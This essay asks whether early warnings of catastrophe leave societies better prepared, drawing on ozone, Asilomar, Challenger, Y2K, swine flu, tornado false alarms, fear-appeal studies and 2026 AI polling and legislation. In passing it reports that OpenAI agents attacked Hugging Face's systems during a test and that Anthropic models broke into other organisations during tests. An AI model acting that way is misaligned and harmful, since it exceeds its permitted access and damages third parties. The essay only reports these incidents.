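A company that feared a catastrophe and one that only wanted to hold back its rivals would both ask Congress to regulate the whole industry. Both would say that stopping would be useless unless their rivals stopped too. An observer therefore cannot infer a company's motive from these statements, or from its publishing a frightening essay.

Sincere and strategic companies should behave differently when safety conflicts with their own advantage. A sincere company would accept rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors, take cheap precautions before anyone required them, keep its promises when they became expensive, and let somebody else choose its inspectors. A strategic one would favour rules with high fixed costs and time its sacrifices to suit investors.

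By these standards Anthropic's record is mixed. The revenue thresholds count in its favour, as does the proposed wait before new models can help build their successors, which would mostly hold back the leading company. The abandoned pledge counts heavily against it. OpenAI has been more willing to delay a product than to accept a law. The evidence is consistent with both companies believing much of what they say and also wanting to win. Neither Andreessen's honest Baptist nor his cynical bootlegger describes them very well.

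Inspectors are the easiest part of this to fix. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have had employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. *The American Conservative* objects that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and these ties don't show that its staff would hide anything. Amodei defends the arrangement by comparing it with the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to the government, and the banks don't choose them.

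## Whether early warnings leave societies better prepared

A correct warning reduces harm only if people with some power hear it, they believe it, someone makes an institution responsible for the danger, the institution adopts a measure, and the measure works. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

### Ozone, recombinant DNA and *Challenger*

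In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss. Americans soon bought fewer spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Then progress slowed. Industry found other uses for the gases, and in March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research.

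Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreements phased them out almost completely. A UN assessment in 2022 expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The warning eventually led to effective action, but the treaty took 13 years, and conditions were favourable because a few companies made most of the gases and DuPont, the largest, could hope to sell the substitutes.

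Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that the delegates left the ozone hole out of their talks because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. They were building on a convention that governments had signed before they knew of the hole. The hole probably did help politicians win support for the treaty at home.

The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA were working on it themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to hold off certain gene-splicing experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for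 its grant holders. The warning led to rules within two years mainly because the scientists who gave it could stop their own experiments and the main funder could enforce the rules.

It is harder to say whether the rules prevented any harm. Nobody has traced an epidemic to such an experiment, but later tests suggested that most of the experiments had been fairly safe, and the institutes began relaxing the rules within three years. The precautions did make some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment. If Asilomar was a false alarm, it did fairly little damage, because officials could loosen the rules as they learned more.

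As Price recounts, engineers at the contractor Thiokol predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but withdrew that advice after a NASA official asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. NASA had procedures for weighing such warnings, but the people running them judged the risk very differently from the engineers. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, noted that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 launches, while the engineers he asked said about one in 100.

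NASA flew the shuttles 135 times before retiring them in 2011 and lost two, even though it had made them safer after the first loss. The probability of losing at least two was about 39 per cent if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. The losses strongly favour the engineers' figure, but events rarely settle a dispute over the probability of a disaster this clearly.

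### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would take the year 2000 for 1900. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did nothing until the 1990s. By common estimates, they then spent between $300 billion and $600 billion. When the date came, few things went wrong. A ground station for American spy satellites failed for a few days. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received false results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

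Many people decided that the Y2K problem had been a hoax. Successful repairs and a false alarm look the same on the day, as they do whenever a warning leads people to prevent what it predicted. But engineers could test for the failure in advance by setting an unrepaired system's clock forward. When the car maker Chrysler tried this at a factory in Michigan, the security system locked and nobody could get out. Such tests show that the danger was real in the systems that failed them, but not that everybody who spent money needed to.

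Italy and Russia started preparing for the year 2000 computer bug late, spent far less than Britain or the United States, and fared about as well. The economist John Quiggin took this as evidence that Australia and similar countries had overspent. However, Russia relied less on computers, and Italian firms used a lot of foreign software that its makers had already repaired for all users. Countries that started late could also learn from the others which equipment was safe to leave alone.

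Quiggin had better evidence from within the richer countries, where many small firms and schools had done little to prepare and had few problems. This suggests that a shop could wait for its till to fail and then repair it, but it doesn't show that a power company could have done the same.

### Do predicted catastrophes usually fail to arrive?

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things that were predicted to destroy civilisation and haven't. It says each prediction should be judged on its own merits, but also that the "demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

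Some people who gave early warnings have been badly wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Nothing on that scale happened. Because he had ruled out a rescue, he couldn't defend his forecast by saying that better crops had prevented the deaths, and people were right to trust his later forecasts less.

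But the list is a weak general argument. Even if each of those four dangers had a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation by now, it would not be surprising that none has, and a nuclear war could still happen.

Palladium's own history also shows that a simple count misses warnings that were partly right. It dates the first popular fear of this kind to just after the First World War, when writers across the West expected another war with better weapons to destroy civilisation. They were wrong about that, but the Second World War killed something like 70 million people, and Palladium credits some of the writers with foreseeing the bombing of cities. People had also acted on the warnings by founding the League of Nations and signing the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships, but these measures failed to prevent the war.

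Palladium found no comparable public fear during the Industrial Revolution. Such fear arose only after four years of industrialised killing in the First World War, which suggests that people were extrapolating from what they had just lived through rather than simply being pessimistic.

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* compares AI warnings with predictions of an ice-free Arctic and drowned cities, whose dates it says have passed. These are among the more extreme climate forecasts. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 matched what happened, or 14 after allowing for how much greenhouse gas and other pollution people actually emitted. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, whom The Dossier criticises for signing the 2023 extinction statement, drew the opposite lesson, saying that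 people had ignored early warnings about the climate and would be smart to think AI through.

### The record of alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, examined 14 hazards, most of which governments were slow to control. Reports of injuries from radiation go back to 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, a century before Britain banned the last type. The agency says governments were slow because prevention usually has an immediate cost and everyone can see who pays it, while the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. However, according to PreventionWeb, five stories in the second volume, published in 2013, show the benefits of acting quickly.

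Collections like this can't show how often warnings are right, because the editors chose hazards that turned out to be real. For the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checked them against later science. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was now "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the suspected danger did not exist.

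| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The 88 also included damage to the ozone layer, which was classed as a real risk, so critics had dismissed one of the best-founded warnings as a scare.

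Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had already concluded from these cases that fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precaution. That conclusion goes too far, because if all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28.

The definition also leaves out warnings that did harm even though no regulator acted on them. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism was false, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of it. But no government withdrew the vaccine, so the table does not count the claim as a false alarm.

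The 88 cases are a biased sample too. Most came from a few critics, so the list contains the warnings those critics chose to complain about and omits alarms that people soon forgot. Some of the verdicts are also debatable, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge. They list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, which many food scientists would dispute. We therefore can't estimate what share of warnings are false from either their review or the agency's histories. The review does show that a critic's claim that a particular warning was false is poor evidence that it was false.

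The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus that resembled the flu of 1918, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was several times more common among the vaccinated. Six of the patients had died, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

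Ford's decision to buy the vaccine was still defensible. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would prevent half of a similar loss, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7 per cent.

The decision to start vaccinating people at once is harder to defend. One scientific adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. A few officials apparently dismissed this during a coffee break because they thought distribution would take too long, and the full committee never properly discussed it. Storing the vaccine would have cost nearly as much but, as things turned out, would have spared people its side effects.

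### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Tornadoes provide the most evidence on this question, because American forecasters issue thousands of tornado warnings and about three in four are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings, which is a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

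This is a large effect, about as large as that of giving people more time to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by warning of more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the forecaster James Spann as having no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80 per cent of the warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year, but that was close to the national average, so Birmingham's false-alarm rate alone can't explain the deaths there.

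Other research has found much weaker effects or none. After two hurricanes in 1996, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents of the Carolina coast why they had left or stayed, and found that an earlier needless evacuation had made little difference. Surveys of more than 4,000 people in the American South-East found that residents had little idea how often their local tornado warnings were false, and that the true rate did not predict whether they took shelter. People may be slower to react than they realise, or the areas with more false alarms may differ in some way that Simmons and Sutter didn't measure.

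Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, ran an experiment in 2015 that avoids the second problem. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but cutting the rate slightly made no clear difference. Telling people the probability of frost helped more, making them more willing to follow the advice and improving their decisions. This is a reason to give a probability when warning about AI, provided the number is meaningful.

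After a tornado warning, everybody knows within the hour whether the tornado came, but most forecasts of extinction from AI have no deadline and can't clearly fail. Those that do have a date will test the cry-wolf effect. If AI is under firm control at the start of 2028, people who remember Jacob Coxon saying that it could be out of control by the end of 2027 may listen less to the next researcher who resigns, even though a forecast of what "could" happen would not strictly have been wrong.

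### What was in place before the summer of 2026

Governments and companies had made several arrangements for dangerous AI before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

| Arrangement | Start | Connection with earlier warnings | Limits in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American safety institutes | 2023 | Close, especially in Britain | Tested models by agreement and could not block them |
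| Company safety frameworks | From 2023 | Close | Companies could rewrite them |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Partial | Fines not due to begin until August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Close | Narrow definition of an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Close | Not yet in force |

SB 53 is the most clearly connected to the warnings. It replaced the vetoed SB 1047, which was co-sponsored by the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement. The British institute grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's government set up in spring 2023, when warnings about AI were constantly in the news. The company frameworks came largely from staff who had worried about catastrophe for years.

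The European rules have mixed origins. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, hardly dealt with general-purpose models, and legislators gave them much more attention after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the act also responded to the open letter calling for a pause. They found parts of it needlessly alarmist but agreed with its main message.

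None of these arrangements prevented the attack. It took place during one of OpenAI's own tests, which the institutes had no power to stop. It is also unclear whether California's law, SB 53, required a report. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's computers that hurts nobody might not meet either condition. After the attack, the companies slowed some of their work, but they largely decided for themselves how much and for how long.

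The precautions may have contributed to the accidents. AI companies test what their models can do in a cyberattack partly because people warned them about the danger, and both OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests. The swine flu vaccine was a similar case, except that the danger the AI companies were testing for proved to be real.

Earlier warnings deserve more credit for the investigation. Ajeya Cotra, who helped with it, had spent years at Open Philanthropy. That organisation had begun funding work on AI catastrophes about a decade before the investigation, when few other funders took them seriously. Without people like her, the public would probably have learned less about what the agents did, and learned it later.

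### Congress before and after the November elections

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, so it could not have prompted the bill.

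By September senators were negotiating a bill of their own. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, from 11 September, described a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The bill would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in court. Four days later Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also send in auditors. President Trump said existing powers were enough.

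Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a fairly toothless measure on AI's electricity costs. The accord that the company heads signed with Trump that September was voluntary.

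Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte's support, to add audits of AI that helps build its own successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI safety caucus, which planned to help Congress respond quickly to AI malfunctions. House Democrats had also asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them (National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*).

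Early in December there was still no consensus on a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. One dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal to override them for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

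The definition of a catastrophe will matter as much as the votes. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* praises a draft by Anthropic for setting a clear threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A clear threshold makes it harder for a president to shut down a company he dislikes. But it would also leave the government unable to act on smaller incidents, unless they were evidence that something much worse was likely.

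#### Did the warnings or the incidents move Congress?

Reuters named both the warnings and the attack on Hugging Face as sources of pressure in September, and they are hard to separate because each affected the other. Dario Amodei said the attack had helped change his mind about slowing down, so his warning was partly a result of it. The attack also alarmed people more because they had heard for years that something like it might happen.

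The contents of the bills are better evidence than their timing of whether legislators were responding to events or to warnings. The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let people sue when an AI agent hacks them, and is clearly a response to the summer's events. Ted Cruz, one of the Senate negotiators, said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". No AI system had caused such a disaster, so he can only have been responding to warnings. The proposed ban on superintelligence also concerns something that does not yet exist.

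It seems likely that the warnings supplied most of the ideas and the incidents persuaded more legislators to consider them. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that senators had convened technology leaders three years earlier, and that one of the senators, John Hickenlooper, conceded "a perception that we haven't done anything". Warnings alone had been enough to prompt action in Sacramento, but evidently not in Washington.

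The election result is weaker evidence about either. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but many of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

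## What warnings do to the people who hear them

Some critics of AI warnings think that people who hear about extinction will care less about biased software and lost jobs. Others think the warnings will frighten people into giving up. Researchers have tested the first prediction with headlines about AI, but most of the evidence on fear comes from health and climate campaigns.

### Do headlines about extinction distract readers?

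In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested what they call the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

Hoes and Gilardi gave three groups of participants five headlines each, with the opening lines of each story. One group read about catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in how they were written. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be.

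The participants were 3,000 Americans in Study 1 (February 2024), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2 (May), and 4,800 Americans in Study 3 (June). The table shows the average difference between people who read about catastrophe and those who read nothing. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

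| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
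| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but they did not appear to distract readers from present harms. Six of the seven ratings of present harms rose, although only the rise in Study 1 was statistically significant.

The exception is the rated impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass an unadjusted test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Study 3 found a slight rise instead, but it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement about each kind of outcome instead of one picked at random. Either difference might have affected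 the result. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

Hoes and Gilardi report finding no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their title and describes the table better. Whatever people had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated catastrophe and present harms about equal in impact. Perhaps many of them didn't picture extinction literally, or gave a high rating to anything that sounded serious.

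Reading five headlines once can't show the effect of months of front-page coverage. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so if that news had already distracted everybody, the experiment would not have detected it. And a participant can rate both bias and extinction as serious, whereas an editor or a minister has to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones, and the evidence supports her for individual readers.

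### An evening at Harvard

A lecture gives people more to think about than five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience also asked questions.

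*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's opinions at the start and end of the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

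| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups had started with similar estimates, and the newcomers moved most. Almost any persuasive talk would have this effect, whether or not it was right, because the others had already heard the arguments. The two experts who moved down are too few to mean much. If experts who changed their minds were equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time.

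The study had no control group, such as people who heard a different lecture or a debate between Soares and someone who thinks he is wrong, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from his argument. Soares had co-written the book, gave the talk and then co-wrote the study with Kestin, who was on stage with him. Although the poll was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what Soares hoped for. The answer ranges were also wide, so someone who went from 59 to 61 per cent would count as having moved 20 points. No one asked the audience again a month later.

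The audience was not typical either. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and people who find talk of extinction absurd probably stayed at home. The audience's average estimate at the start was about ten times the median AI researcher's answer to a similar question in 2023, which was 5 per cent. Still, the results show that blunt talk of extinction need not put off willing listeners. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 per cent before the event to 85 per cent afterwards.

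### Does fear make people give up?

Michael Mann criticised climate doomers because, he argued, despair leads to the same inaction as denial. Psychologists have studied a related question since the 1950s through fear appeals, which are messages that stress the harm people will suffer if they don't follow advice such as to stop smoking or get vaccinated.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, a frightening message had a modest effect, moving people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended rather than towards giving up. About 61 per cent of the people who saw one would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

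Some theories predicted that very frightening messages would make people stop paying attention. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at studies that compared several levels of fear and found no sign that the strongest messages did worse than moderate ones. They also tested a theory that reminders of death make people cling to whatever supports their self-esteem. If so, a message that mentioned death would backfire when it told people to give up something they were proud of, like fast driving. The results didn't support this prediction.

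Messages were more effective on average when they included what researchers call an efficacy statement, which assures people that they are able to follow the advice or that following it will work. Messages without one did not backfire. In an experiment on smokers by Wong and Cappella, frightening messages had no effect on people's intentions when they included little about how to quit, and a strong effect when they included more. In another experiment, by Ordoñana and colleagues, the two kinds of message did about equally well.

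This is awkward for people who warn about AI, because a listener can't protect himself from human extinction the way a smoker can cut his own risk of lung cancer. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who hears only that governments should sign a treaty may feel much the same. Asking people to write to a legislator that week at least gives them something they can do. A letter also has to be written only once, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for one-time actions.

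Legislators are in a better position to act. Soares told *New York* magazine, in an interview that Zvi quotes, that he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. He said that when he went to Washington in the autumn of 2026 to see one representative, about six members of Congress came through the room asking how much time there was and what they should do. This is only his account, but it suggests that alarm had made them look for something to do.

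#### Do people act, or only say they will?

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which opponents say that such messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the larger meta-analysis with one from 2013, which found that threats worked only when people felt able to act. The 2013 analysis used six studies, because it accepted only experiments that had varied both the threat and the advice and then measured what people did.

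Much of this research is weak on what people actually did. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening version of a flipchart presentation made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the larger meta-analysis, advised against relying on fear alone. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she said that teaching people the skills they need to change would probably work better in most situations.

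### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer match for AI risk than smoking is, because no individual can prevent either. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, in the "doom and gloom" style, emphasised the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad about them. Others stressed that scientists agree about climate change, or asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future. A control group read a passage of literature.

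Participants then said how far they believed in climate change, whether they supported measures such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. Finally, they could choose to do a dull task, which was to search through numbers for certain combinations. The researchers paid for a tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other message, and it worked even on people who doubted climate change. But it also reduced the number of trees planted. People who think doom gets attention and people who think it discourages effort can therefore both cite this experiment.

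The fall in tree planting is weaker evidence of despair than it looks. Three other messages also lowered it, including the letter to a child, which raised support for climate policy more than any other message. The messages that lowered planting also took the longest to read or complete, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, some of the negative effects remained. They think people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against so large a problem, but they did not test this directly.

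For AI, the results on policy are probably more relevant than those on trees, because people who warn about AI mostly want new laws. No message lowered average support for climate policy, but the gloomy message lowered it among people who started out sceptical or unsure. Few participants were sceptics, since average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100. If AI warnings work the same way, they may spread widely and please people who are already worried, while making doubters less willing to support a law. They would then do more harm than good in any country where doubters hold the deciding votes.

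### From worry to support for regulation

Many people find speculative risks remote because they have never seen them happen. To make such risks feel closer, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives after some event. The event was a cyberattack on satellites in one experiment, with 894 people, and a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by government cuts to training funds, in another, with 1,007.

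People can find a danger vivid without wanting the government to do more about it. In both experiments, people who wrote their own story felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's, by 0.38 and 0.36 standard deviations. Writing also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations in one experiment, but it raised support for science funding by only 0.16 in the other. Support for science funding showed no clear rise compared with people who had used the system to write about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also measured support differently in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap.

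Evidence on whether AI warnings raise support for regulation is less direct. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in the spring of 2022 and about 500 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose in both parties, and most among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured it by then. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause had all come out between the surveys, and the extinction statement appeared during the second. The officials may have been responding to the warnings, the products, or both. Many also said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI.

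### Opinion polls before and after September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei added their own warnings within days. The best test of whether this changed public opinion would be to compare answers to the same question before and after. Reuters and Ipsos had been asking Americans since March whether AI was good or bad for society. In a poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said its impact was negative, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a sample of 1,277 people, chance alone could easily produce a change of that size. The question is also broad, covering concerns from job losses to electricity bills.

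Other pollsters asked more directly about danger or speed, but there are no earlier answers to compare with theirs. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported one that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published another a month after Coxon resigned. For comparison, the table begins with a 2023 poll, cited by Kestin and Soares, that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. That poll used the exact words of the extinction statement. The other questions are shortened in the table.

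| Poll | Americans asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% agreed |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Public First, same poll | 2,064 adults | Should development pause to reduce the risks? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
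| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | Adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Most voters already agreed with the extinction statement in 2023, so their agreement in 2026 can't be due only to that September's news. Agreement also depends on who is asked. In 2024, only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed agreed with the same statement.

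Some of the answers are hard to take literally. If 17 per cent of American adults, about 45 million people, think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, few of them can be living as though they believe it. At least 15 per cent of respondents to the same poll saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. People may tell a pollster that the danger is real much as they say that politicians are corrupt.

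Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop, but most people don't. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, found that most wanted it to slow down and very few wanted it to stop. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is compatible with slowing down only if China slows down too. More people worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own.

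#### How much do people care?

People can agree that a danger is serious without giving anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. Because respondents could call all of these goals important, their answers are weak evidence of what they would give up for any one of them.

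The pollster David Shor found that nearly two-thirds of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. But when he ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came only 22nd, roughly level with crime, as Zvi reports. It had been climbing fast, though, and Shor said its importance to voters had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous year.

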